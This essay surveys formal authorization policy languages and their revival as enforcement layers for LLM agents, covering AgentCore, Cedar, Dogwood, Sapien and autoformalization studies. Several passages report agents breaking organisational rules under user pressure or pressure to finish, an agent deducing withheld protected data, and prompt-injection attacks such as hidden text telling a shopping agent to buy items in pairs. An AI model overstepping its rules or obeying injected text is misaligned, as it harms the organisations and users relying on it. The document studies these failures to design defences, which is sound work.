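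Kubernetes, too, explains only part of OPA's adoption. The *Open Policy Agent 2021 Survey Summary* reports more than 300 responses from finance, health care, the public sector and other fields, and attributes adoption to authorization needs "across the stack", meaning at many levels of a company's software. Kubernetes may have brought OPA into companies that then found other uses for it, but the survey doesn't establish which use came first.

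### What developers reported in 2025

Many developers still wrote authorization rules in ordinary code even after easier policy languages such as Cedar appeared. In the Permit.io survey, 62.2% of developers had built their own authorization system. More than half had never used any of the popular policy languages, according to Windley's *Why Do Policy Languages Feel So Hard?* (2025).

Windley suggests six reasons. Policy languages describe rules instead of steps, which is unfamiliar to many programmers, and they use jargon such as "principal". Trying out a policy may require constructing a whole request. Editing tools are poor, simple policies quickly become complicated, and a mistake can cause a security breach. These reasons are plausible, but they are his guesses, not answers from the survey. Bass instead suggests that teams write their own systems because existing tools don't fit cleanly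 into their architecture, which is closer to what Forrester and Swan had described twelve years earlier.

The survey also weakens the claim that companies don't want fine-grained control. Nearly half of the developers had used attribute-based rules, and more than half planned to adopt finer-grained authorization within a year. Three in four would consider switching to an online authorization service. Permit.io sells such a service, so it had an interest in these results, and people often don't carry out their plans. The respondents all had experience building authorization, so developers in general have probably used policy languages even less.

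### Agent institutions

Multi-agent systems researchers wrote about why industry had not adopted their work, but they discussed agent technology as a whole, not electronic institutions in particular.

*Moving multi-agent systems from research to practice* (DeLoach, 2009) names three obstacles. Researchers did not agree on basic concepts such as roles and organisations, had no common notation, and lacked flexible development methods fit for industrial use. DeLoach had created such a method himself, so he may have been inclined to see methods as the answer. He also concedes, more damagingly, that for every successful multi-agent system one can imagine a conventional program that would do the job equally well. Researchers had not shown that agents made systems cheaper, more reliable or more flexible.

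DeLoach acknowledged that it might be too early to judge. The first object-oriented language dated from 1967, but object-oriented programming did not become mainstream until the 1990s.

In *Introduction*, Weyns, Parunak and Shehory (2009) summarise a conference discussion among more than 100 researchers and engineers. They argue that academics and companies wanted different things. Academics earned recognition by solving new and difficult problems, and often ignored how robust or easy to use their solutions were. Companies cared about new solutions only if those solutions eventually made money. Researchers also promoted agents as a new way of thinking, but customers mainly wanted to know what the software would do for them.

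This separation could reinforce itself. As companies lost interest, researchers heard less about real needs and were more likely to work on the wrong problems, which gave companies less reason to take part. Some public funders then also cut their support. Weyns and colleagues add that standards from research groups had historically had much less influence than those from industry. Two of the three authors worked for companies, one of them at IBM, so this view did not come only from universities.

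Eleven years later, after more than 25 years in agent research, Dignum and Dignum wrote that agents had failed to deliver in electronic commerce, web services, games and social simulation. They no longer blamed the field's youth and instead gave two main causes. People outside the field had no agent platform they could easily use, whereas anyone could download a deep learning package and start work. Agent theories also left out essential parts of the problems they were meant to solve. In video games, for instance, they covered a character's goals but not how to move its body.

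Better tools would not have been enough to get electronic institutions widely adopted. ISLANDER and AMELI let a designer build and run a market without programming it from scratch, but few markets had software agents available to trade in them. MASFIT, the strongest candidate for real use, served fish auctions that already had buyers, goods and a way to take payment. This fits the view that institutions lacked participants more than they lacked formal rules.

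However, participants alone might not have created demand for the researchers' languages. Online marketplaces attracted huge numbers of strangers, mostly human, but their operators could write the rules into their own software. As with authorization, application code was a strong alternative to these languages.

### Which explanations survive

The enforcement gap is the best-supported explanation. The developers of KAoS described it, and analysts on both sides of the XACML dispute recognised the difficulty of changing applications. Swan's experience with packaged software also supports this explanation. It is reasonable to infer that ready-made enforcement in Kubernetes helped Rego overcome its difficult notation. Ponder shows that a good technical route to enforcement was not enough without wide distribution.

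Weak demand remains a plausible explanation only in a narrower form. Companies needed access control, and some needed fine-grained control, but many could meet the need with roles and their own code. Lockhart and Swan described this competition, and the 2025 survey suggests that it continues. Demand for obligations, sanctions and delegation is much less well documented, though Davis's complaint shows that it existed in at least one large organisation.

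The need for a shared vocabulary was a serious obstacle between organisations, as Levinson testified from experience, but within one organisation it mainly added work. Writing rules also took real effort, though this does not explain the overall pattern well, because Rego spread while Ponder declined.

Electronic institutions probably saw little adoption mainly because there were no open agent societies to use them. Dignum and Dignum document the absence of such societies, but its effect on demand is an inference. It matters less for KAoS, because an organisation could have used KAoS to control software it already had.

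Low demand partly explains the dependence on a single laboratory, since a system with paying customers can continue after its grants end. This dependence could also have reduced demand, because few customers will rely on software that may lose its developers. Commercial ownership did not remove this risk. Securent's first customer was a large bank and Cisco acquired the company, but its product still stalled.

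## Which formal rules do LLM agents run under today?

AWS sells a policy engine for LLM agents, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS previewed it in December 2025 and released it for general use in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). At first, its rules covered only single requests. Since August 2026, customers have also been able to write rules about what an agent did earlier. Researchers have built prototypes with other rules of this kind.

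The product has both advantages that helped Open Policy Agent in Kubernetes: a ready-made enforcement point and ready-made terms. A language model only produces text. To issue a refund, it writes a request to use a tool (a function in ordinary software), and another program carries out the request. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts these requests. The terms come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, in which each tool's description lists its name and arguments. AWS generates a Cedar schema from these descriptions, so nobody has to write an ontology first.

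### One refund request

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online retailer's customer service agent. With shorter names for the actions, two of its policies are:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
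when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The first permits refunds under $500, and the second forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Suppose that a customer wants $350 back for a coat bought 40 days ago:

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it can use. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would refuse in every case.
2. The model writes a request to use `ProcessRefund`, with the amount and the date of the order.
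3. The gateway intercepts the request and passes it to the Cedar engine, along with facts about the user from a signed login token.
4. Cedar finds that the permission fits and the ban doesn't, so it allows the request.
5. The gateway forwards the request to the refund tool and logs the decision.

A request for $620 would fail at the fourth step because no policy permits it. A customer might persuade the model to request $620, but the model doesn't decide whether the request is approved.

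However, the model supplies the order date in this example. If it writes last week's date for a year-old order, the ban doesn't apply, and the refund goes through unless the refund tool checks the date itself. AWS distinguishes facts in the login token, which the model cannot alter, from tool arguments, which the model writes. Cedar can require an argument to stay within limits, but it can't check whether the argument is true.

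AgentCore also checks policies before they take effect, as KAoS did. In another of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The ban makes the permission useless. When an administrator attaches such policies to a gateway, AgentCore rejects the change and describes the problem.

The gateway governs only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that can run scripts on a computer may be able to bypass it. In May 2026, AWS released Rex, an open-source program for such scripts. A script under Rex can reach the computer only through a special library, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy, according to Kiteworks' *Runtime Policy Enforcement for Agentic AI Systems*.

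### Evidence of use

AWS's announcements of these features include no customer names or user counts. General availability means that AWS sells and supports the product, but it doesn't show how many companies rely on it.

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has a similar system in production, also private and without usage figures. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests a simplified version that uses Cedar. In this design, the system can permit a request, deny it, or hold it until someone outside the agent decides. It can also remove records or fields from a tool's response before the model receives them. The data owner sets limits for all agents, and a second policy for a particular agent can only narrow them.

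The researchers gave agents tasks in simulated versions of two business programs, Jira and ServiceNow, with and without the system. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. Across 3,621 trials with four models, the failure rate in their main comparison was 57.6% without the system and 0.2% with it. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although agents more often completed permitted work without a leak. In four cases, an agent worked out a protected value that the system had withheld.

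The researchers work for Redpanda, and the trials used no live services. Still, the results suggest that checking and filtering each exchange can prevent most leaks of known sensitive data. The researchers did not test rules about earlier actions.

### Why one request is not enough

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) points out that before LLM agents, companies could usually check each request separately because application code fixed the order of the steps. An LLM agent chooses its steps as it works, so companies can no longer rely on application code to fix the order. This weakens application code as an alternative to policy languages, and it had been the most successful one.

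Suppose a firm wants to forbid an agent from sending external email after it has read a finance file. In one session, the agent reads the canteen menu and then emails a supplier. In another, it reads the quarterly results and then sends the same supplier an identical email. Both emails produce the same request, r. An engine that decides from the request alone computes a function d(r), so it must permit both emails or forbid both. The firm's rule requires a function d(h, r), where h is the session history.

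A developer could have the application add a field such as `readFinanceFile` to each request. Cedar could then enforce the rule, but the application would have to track every file the agent reads, just as it had to count missing receipts.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this workaround "a correctness and performance pathology, not a solution". In the proposed architecture, one component (the first plane) decides on each action, and a company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data (the other four) carry out the decision. Tallam does not design a policy language for it but lists five requirements, which current languages meet only in part:

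| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules about delegation chains | Permit a payment only if the user and every agent in the chain have the right to make it |
| Narrowing | Once an agent has read a finance file, remove its right to send external email for the rest of the session |
| More outcomes than yes and no | Rewrite a request, hold it or refer it to a person |
| Rules about the session | Forbid an action if the agent read a finance file earlier |
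| One decision for several controls | Derive instructions for network, identity, device and data systems from a single policy |

Delegation matters because one LLM agent often passes work to another. If a user has the set of rights K₀ and the agents in the chain have K₁, …, Kₙ, the last agent should be able to use only

K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

An engine that checks only the last caller cannot enforce this.

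The need for several controls comes from Tallam's own design, so other companies may not share it. Tallam built the core of the decision component, which took microseconds per decision, but has not tested the whole architecture with live agents.

### Dogwood

AWS's answer to the problem of history is Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. If reading finance files and sending external email are separate tools, the firm's rule could be written:

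```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_external_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        Action::"read_finance_file"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The gateway records the agent's requests and their results. When the agent tries to send an email, the policy engine checks whether the agent has finished reading a finance file in the past 24 hours of the session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the engine then puts the answer in a field of the request and lets Cedar decide. Dogwood relies on the workaround that Tallam dismissed, but the policy engine does the tracking instead of application developers.

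A Dogwood rule can also match values between an earlier action and the present one. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of a bank that requires a supervisor's approval for refunds of more than $500:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
    formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
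        output.approved: true,
        input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id
    }
};
```

Suppose the agent tries to refund $620 for charge 81. The ban applies unless a supervisor approved charge 81 in the past 30 minutes, and an approval of charge 80 doesn't count. The gateway has recorded the approval tool's answer, whereas in the Cedar version of the grade rule, the application reported whether the director had approved.

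The rule would still let the agent refund the same charge twice on one approval. To prevent this, the bank could use Dogwood's `since` operator to require that no refund has gone through since the approval.

Matching could also solve the retailer's problem with false order dates. AWS documents a rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up in the past hour. The retailer could likewise accept only an order date that an earlier lookup returned.

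Dogwood can also count actions and add up amounts, but the rule's author must decide which events to count. InfoQ gives an example in which an agent with a $5,000 limit on transfers requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. A rule that adds up requests stops the third.

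AgentCore limits how much history a rule can use. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a policy engine can have up to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three time operators, and none can look back more than 24 hours. Each rule covers only one session. The customer's application supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. An agent could read a finance file in one session and email an outsider in the next without the rule blocking it. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate usage limits for each user, but these work per second or per minute and can't express the finance rule.

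Conditions about history also prevent the use of Cedar's analysis tools, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Losing these tools matters because rules about history are easy to get wrong. In AWS's post on temporal policies, a private bank wants its trading agent to have a recent price for every trade and to trade no more than $60,000 per session, among other requirements. The sample code states these requirements as separate permissions, but Dogwood needs only one applicable permission to allow an action, and one of the samples permits any trade under $25,000. If the bank installed all the samples, the agent could make such a trade with an old price and after reaching the session limit.

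Another sample is meant to stop trading when a human adviser has been out of contact for 15 minutes, but it permits trading only when the adviser has been out of contact for that long. AWS's post on the refund rule avoids the first mistake by writing limits as bans.

### Sapien and Omega

Sapien is a research prototype, mostly from Google, in which a language model writes a separate policy for each task, based on the user's request, before the agent starts. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sapien* that no fixed policy suits a general assistant. For example, sending money is right if the user asks the agent to refund a friend, but not if the user asks for a summary of an inbox.

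The policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted sequences. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", it might be:

```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(same_as_received))
```

The dot means "then", and `@past` stores the result of the first step. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the payment with the stored transactions. Other symbols allow a choice between steps, repetition, or two sequences that the agent may interleave. Sapien turns the pattern into a graph of states and arrows, much like a scene in an electronic institution, and blocks any tool call that doesn't match an available arrow. A policy for summarising a finance file would have no arrow for sending email, so Sapien would block that call.

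Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. They compared it with an allow-list of the tools that each task needs. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The policies blocked these shares of attacks:

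| Test | Allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks on each of four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Sapien helped most on Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools the task itself required. Having a policy reduced task completion only slightly, by one to five of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo and from 45 to 43 of the 80 runs on the Toolathlon subset.

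These results don't show how much of the benefit came from rules about history. The allow-list ignored a tool's arguments, whereas Sapien could restrict them, for example by fixing the recipient of an email. Cedar can do this too. A comparison with single-request rules that restrict arguments would have separated the effect of using history from the effect of restricting arguments.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded depended on meaning. For instance, an attacker could change a rejection into "strong hire" in a summary of job interviews, because no exact rule can determine whether a summary is faithful. With Sapien, a Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without a policy. The model spent 148 of the 679 seconds writing the policy, while each exact check took less than a millisecond.

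*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) takes a simpler approach. It presents Omega, a prototype that runs agents inside hardware-protected virtual machines. Omega has a small policy language with terms for the tool, its arguments, the number of calls so far and the user's consent. A compiler translates these policies into Rego, and Open Policy Agent evaluates them.

In one of their attacks, hidden text tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The policy allows one purchase:

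```
functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)
```

Here `le` means "less than or equal to". The same counter could express the finance rule by permitting external email only while the number of calls to `read_finance_file` is zero. This works only if finance files have their own tool. If the agent opens every file with a general `open` tool, the number of calls doesn't show whether any of them opened a finance file. The language also has no term for the order of two calls or the time between them.

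Other prototypes support order and time directly. *VIGIL* (2026) has rules that require one step before another and match values between them, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to check the meaning of operators such as "once" and "since". But agents may not often need elaborate timing rules. When *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied general rules to recorded tool calls, detecting that a certain type of action had occurred was enough. The study used invented logs to show that elapsed time alone could change a decision.

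### What has returned from KAoS

By 2013, KAoS offered most of the features that developers are now adding to agent policies. AgentCore has brought back some of them:

| Feature | KAoS | AgentCore | Prototypes and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and state | Conditions on past events, such as two failed logins in five days | Up to 24 hours within one session | Sapien follows a whole task; Omega counts calls |
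| Obligations | Duties and waivers, with monitors and helpers | None | Small projects have begun to add advice and "soft" duties |
| Delegation | Developers could build it from the basic policy types | Rules refer to one principal per request | Tallam proposes chains in which rights can only shrink |
| Conflict detection | When an administrator writes a policy | When an administrator attaches a Cedar policy, but not for conditions about history | No common approach |
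| Shared ontology | Classes that cover many tools and platforms | Names from each tool's description | Mostly tool names |

Rules that depend on past calls were the easiest to bring back because the gateway already handles every call and can record it. But AgentCore could not enforce the KAoS rule about failed logins, because that rule requires five days of history.

AgentCore still does not support obligations. AWS explains that its policy engine can permit or deny a call but can't make the agent do anything. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's planned features include rules about what must eventually happen. *Product Decision* (2026), from the small PostgreSQL project pg_policy, borrows Dogwood's vocabulary and adds "soft obligations and advice", so at least one outside developer wanted more than permissions and bans.

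Some duties can be turned into conditions on later actions. With the `since` operator, the travel firm could forbid a new booking until the agent has sent the receipt for the last one. The fish market treated unpaid purchases the same way. But an agent that never books again could avoid sending the receipt, and in AgentCore the restriction would disappear after 24 hours or at the start of a new session.

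Delegation has returned only in part. AgentCore can follow a session through several agents, using a token that each passes to the next, though only within one AWS account and region. The token helps connect the agents' actions, but it doesn't let one agent give another a smaller set of rights, as Rei's speech acts did. Redpanda's two levels of policy guarantee that rights can only shrink, but people set both levels in advance.

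Shared ontologies have not returned. In AWS's examples, the retailer's refund tool is called `ProcessRefund` and has an argument called `refundAmount`, while the bank's is called `issue_refund` and its argument is `amount`, so a policy for one does not apply to the other. In KAoS, an administrator could have classed both tools as refunds and written a single limit. In AgentCore, a company with several refund tools has to repeat the limit for each. If it adds another, AgentCore blocks the new tool until a policy permits it, and whoever writes that policy has to remember to include the limit.

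## Can language models take over the work of writing formal rules?

Language models can do much of the drafting, but someone still has to decide what an unclear rule means and check that the formal version matches it. In autoformalization, a language model translates natural-language text into a formal language. This is the strongest reason to expect formal rules to spread further than they did in the 2000s, because an administrator no longer has to learn Rego or write thirty lines of XML. AgentCore already drafts policies from English descriptions.

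### From instructions to Cedar

Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, built a pipeline that takes an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any documents containing the organisation's rules, and turns them into Cedar policies:

1. An ordinary program converts the tool descriptions into a Cedar schema. If a tool for retrieving medical observations accepts a number called `_count`, the schema lists both the tool and the number.
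2. A language model, the generator, reads the schema, instructions and documents, and writes candidate policies.
3. The hard critic, which consists of Cedar's own checking tools, looks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, policies that can never apply and policies that contradict one another. The generator can try again up to three times.
4. The soft critic, another language model, compares the policies with the original text and scores them against a list of criteria. A further model call checks its judgment.
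5. Once the policies pass, a policy engine outside the agent enforces them.

The hard critic catches actions and fields that the schema doesn't declare. But many of the published rules compare the tool's name as plain text, so an invented name is still valid under the schema. A wrong number, such as a limit of $5,000 where the document has $500, is also valid. Only the soft critic can catch these mistakes, and it may miss them.

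The published policy set begins by permitting everything and then adds bans, so an action stays allowed if the pipeline misses the rule against it. One instruction tells the agent to retrieve only the records it needs. Slightly simplified, the ban for one of the tools is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"get_observation", resource)
when { context.input._count > 50 };
```

The limit of 50 records doesn't appear in the instruction. According to a comment in the code, legitimate queries in the recorded runs typically asked for ten records or fewer, so 50 was well above normal use. A hospital might prefer a different limit, or one that depends on the task.

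### The medical records test

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up and updates electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own. For *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had used language models to generate one with 88 requirements and written checks by hand for 23 of them. They had also created 50 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tries to make the agent break a rule.

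Mondl and colleagues gave their pipeline the same policy. They also had a language model copy further constraints from the earlier study's software into Cedar, because the policy text didn't contain them. They then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked at least one action:

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke a hand-written check | Runs that Cedar would block | Runs with an attempted change to a record that Cedar would block |
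|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Dedicated tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Dedicated tools with hand-written checks | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Dedicated tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Dedicated tools with hand-written checks | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

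Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar's rate is consistently higher because the generated rules cover more of the policy, but Cedar's rate was lower with raw web requests. They also don't report how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover. The published set contains 19 rules marked as coming from the policy text.

Mondl and colleagues treat the last column as their stronger result, but it is also worrying. In the ordinary tasks nobody was trying to break a rule, yet Cedar would have stopped almost every run in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that banned all changes would have scored slightly better, because the test measured how much the rules blocked, not whether agents could still do their work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

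Some of the blocks were probably justified. The two bans that applied most often forbid a change until the agent has restated the patient's identity and obtained the user's confirmation, and agents may have skipped these steps. Because the runs were recordings, the agents also could not correct themselves after a refusal.

Other blocks came from rules that fit together badly. One rule, copied from the earlier software, requires any priority on an order for a medical service to be "stat", meaning immediate. Another, from the policy text, forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. A doctor who wants a routine referral can get one only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A check for policies that are impossible to satisfy would not reject these rules, because a "stat" order satisfies both when the user has asked for urgency.

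### How often generated rules are wrong

A better test compares each generated policy with a correct one. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) built 200 cases, each with a requirement in English, a schema and a correct Cedar policy. A solver checked whether the generated policy permitted exactly the same requests as the correct one. A language model that wrote Cedar directly from the English succeeded in 132 cases, or 66%.

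The proposed system, AutoCedar, divides the work into smaller steps. A model drafts a condition for each sentence, and a person or another model approves or rejects it. Software combines the approved conditions into limits on what the policy must permit and refuse. A model then writes the policy and revises it until the solver finds no request that breaks the limits.

This raised the number of correct policies to 178. Three of the other 22 runs did not finish. In the remaining 19, the solver proved that the policy satisfied its limits, but the limits misstated what the organisation wanted. In 16 of those, the limits required the policy to permit something that the correct policy refused. Real documents are probably harder, because a language model had produced the English in these cases from precise specifications.

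Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, used a language model to translate 372 statements into Rego. With a single prompt, the model wrote policies for only 77 of them. Of those policies, 74% passed all their checks, or 15.3% of the full set. A pipeline with separate steps for extracting, writing and testing each rule raised the pass rate to 90.9% on the same 77 statements and to 50.3% on the full set. But the pipeline also generated the tests, so a policy could pass them and still be wrong.

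The mistakes they describe are easy to miss when reading the code:

- "The assigned nurse" became any nurse.
- Conditions such as "for their team" disappeared.
- A ban became a default of permitting nothing, which doesn't stop another rule from permitting the action.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a similar example, in which access to "project files" becomes access to everything whose name starts with `project-`.

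In a small sample, the model given the single prompt also omitted the ownership condition from three of five policies about people's own records. KAoS had trouble with "their own students" because OWL could not express the link between a person and that person's students. Rego can express it, but the policy is still wrong if the model omits it.

### One sentence, two rules

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. They cannot remove the ambiguity in the original English, as an airline policy from τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer service tasks, illustrates. Customers may not change the flights on a basic economy reservation, but they may change the cabin class of any reservation. Suppose that a customer with a basic economy ticket pays for an upgrade and then asks for a later flight. A model could write the ban like this:

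```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"changeFlights", resource)
when { resource.cabin == "basic economy" };
```

It could also write it like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"changeFlights", resource)
when { resource.cabinWhenBooked == "basic economy" };
```

If the ban depends on `cabin`, the upgrade lets the customer change the reservation, but if it depends on `cabinWhenBooked`, the customer still can't. Both versions are valid Cedar and can apply to real requests, so the hard critic would accept either if the schema contained both fields. The airline's database might not record the original cabin class.

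Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that agents disagreed about this point. Two tasks depended on it. Three models attempted each task four times and gave the expected answer in one of 12 attempts at one task and six of 12 at the other. The benchmark's developers later revised both tasks, permitting the workaround in one and refusing it in the other, but did not change the policy.

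Cao identified 17 such gaps in the benchmark's airline and retail policies before looking at what any agent had done. AI tools helped find candidates for human review, so models can help people notice ambiguity as well as translate the text. A solver could then compare the two bans and find a request that only one of them forbids, such as an upgraded customer asking for a later flight. A manager could settle that case without reading any Cedar. But someone has to think of both interpretations first, and only the airline can choose between them.

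### Fixed translation and free translation

KAoS's editor left less to interpretation because the same menu choices always produced the same formal policy, so the English could not diverge from the OWL.

With a language model, an organisation can start from its existing handbook, including rules that no menu provided for. A KAoS administrator, by contrast, could use only concepts that a developer had already defined. However, the English and the formal rule become separate texts, connected only by the model's interpretation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy note that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different policies.

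A fixed translation can also be wrong, as the KAoS approval clause shows, but it is wrong in the same way every time, so developers can correct it once for every policy. People can still choose the wrong menu item. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), a survey of policy-writing tools, concluded that graphical editors were prone to human error and that the automatic generators of the time were unreliable. A model could instead propose menu choices for an administrator to confirm. This would keep the final translation fixed, but rules would again be limited to what the menu offers.

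### Which costs fall and which remain

| Work | Effect of language models |
|---|---|
| Learning the syntax | Mostly removed |
| Drafting rules | Much cheaper |
| Building and matching vocabularies | Probably cheaper, with mistakes |
| Deciding what the rule should be | Remains, though models can point out gaps |
| Supplying trustworthy facts | Remains |
| Building enforcement | Depends on the platform |
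| Checking the formal rules | Grows with the number of rules |

Drafting a policy in correct syntax is nearly a solved problem when it is clear what the policy must do. Given a schema and a formal description of what each policy had to do, AutoCedar produced a satisfactory policy for all 221 tasks in its own benchmark, at an average cost of under five cents.

Producing the vocabulary is harder than writing the rules. Vatsa and colleagues also started from three requirements documents, covering course registration, conference management and health care, without supplying a schema. Of the 316 test requests they wrote, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation produced a vocabulary that could express 253, but its policies decided only 109 of those correctly. Its health care vocabulary was too general to capture distinctions the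 rules depended on.

Such mistakes limit every later step. In one example, band members may download their own album. If the schema records that a user is a band member but not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the problem. The tests covered one application at a time, so they did not measure how well models match one company's `ProcessRefund` to another's `issue_refund`, which looks like a smaller task than building a whole vocabulary.

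A formal rule also needs reliable facts. In the medical test, the user must confirm an allergy review before the agent prescribes a drug. Cedar checks the field `user_confirmed_allergy_check`, which a separate program sets by searching the user's earlier messages for a pattern based on words such as "allergy", "reviewed" and "none". Cedar applies the rule exactly, but its answer can be wrong if the word search is wrong. `directorApproved` in the grade rule has the same weakness.

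Language models can also write enforcement code, which may reduce the work that held back KAoS and XACML. The organisation must still make every relevant action pass through that code, and even AgentCore's gateway cannot guarantee this.

Checking the generated rules may become the largest remaining task. AutoCedar shows the reviewer one small condition at a time, in plain English beside its source sentence, which should be easier than reviewing a whole policy. In a study, 14 participants preferred its policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 comparisons. The study did not test whether people would catch a mistaken condition before approving it.

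### Leaving the rules in English

Organisations may not need formal rules at all if agents follow written instructions well enough. Such instructions need no schema or engine, and they can cover matters that code can't easily check, such as whether an agent should volunteer medical opinions. Models are also getting better at following them. Hong and colleagues put the airline policy in the agent's instructions and measured the share of runs that broke rules software could have enforced. It fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

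A second model can also check the first model's actions against the English text of the policy. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a checker that reads the conversation as well as the policy. On the airline tasks, it caught more violations while blocking less often than guards that examined only the arguments of a tool call. The checker raised the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

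The same researchers later added more structure in *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which compiles each policy into a graph of steps that a checking model uses to guide the agent. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, this raised the share that the agent completed in all four attempts from 42% to 62%. Even an organisation that relies on models to judge compliance may therefore benefit from partly formalising its policy.

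A language model that follows a rule when users cooperate may break it when they pressure it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested the airline's rule that an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative simulated customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks. When customers told it to "just do it and stop asking", it made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

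An organisation that judges agents by results might not notice when they break a rule. In the first set of runs under pressure, Haiku broke the rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave eight of them full marks because the final bookings were correct.

Sikaroudi's software withholds the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contains "yes" or a close equivalent. Agents using it made no unconfirmed changes, and the number of tasks they completed did not differ significantly from the number completed without it. The design guarantees the first result, because the same word test controls the tools and counts the violations, and a reply such as "Yes, but not that one" would pass it.

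Where a rule appears also matters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The rule came either from the user or from an internal document. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work, up to six times, whenever it stopped early. On average, agents broke the rule in these shares of runs:

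| Source of the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had seen the rule's text before it first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 such violations that a judging model examined, the agent had also written the rule down in its reasoning. Clearer wording would probably not have prevented many of these violations, but an enforcement point could have.

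These scenarios were difficult by design, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. The models also varied widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so a company with a reliable model may reasonably see little need for formal rules. But good behaviour without pressure is not enough to show that a model is reliable. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that one commercial model never broke the rules in its tests until the researchers added instructions and software that kept it working, and then it broke them in 27.1% of cases.

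Even where text fails, a simple check is often enough, without rich formal governance. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three policies and judged that software could enforce 93 of them. Only five of the 93 needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information. Most of the others needed checks such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Two of the policies came from benchmarks and language models had generated the third, so companies' real rules may be more complicated. If they are not, language models will mostly make it easier to write the kind of rule that Cedar and Open Policy Agent already handle, or that a programmer can put directly into the tool.

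## Are formal institutions working for LLM agents?

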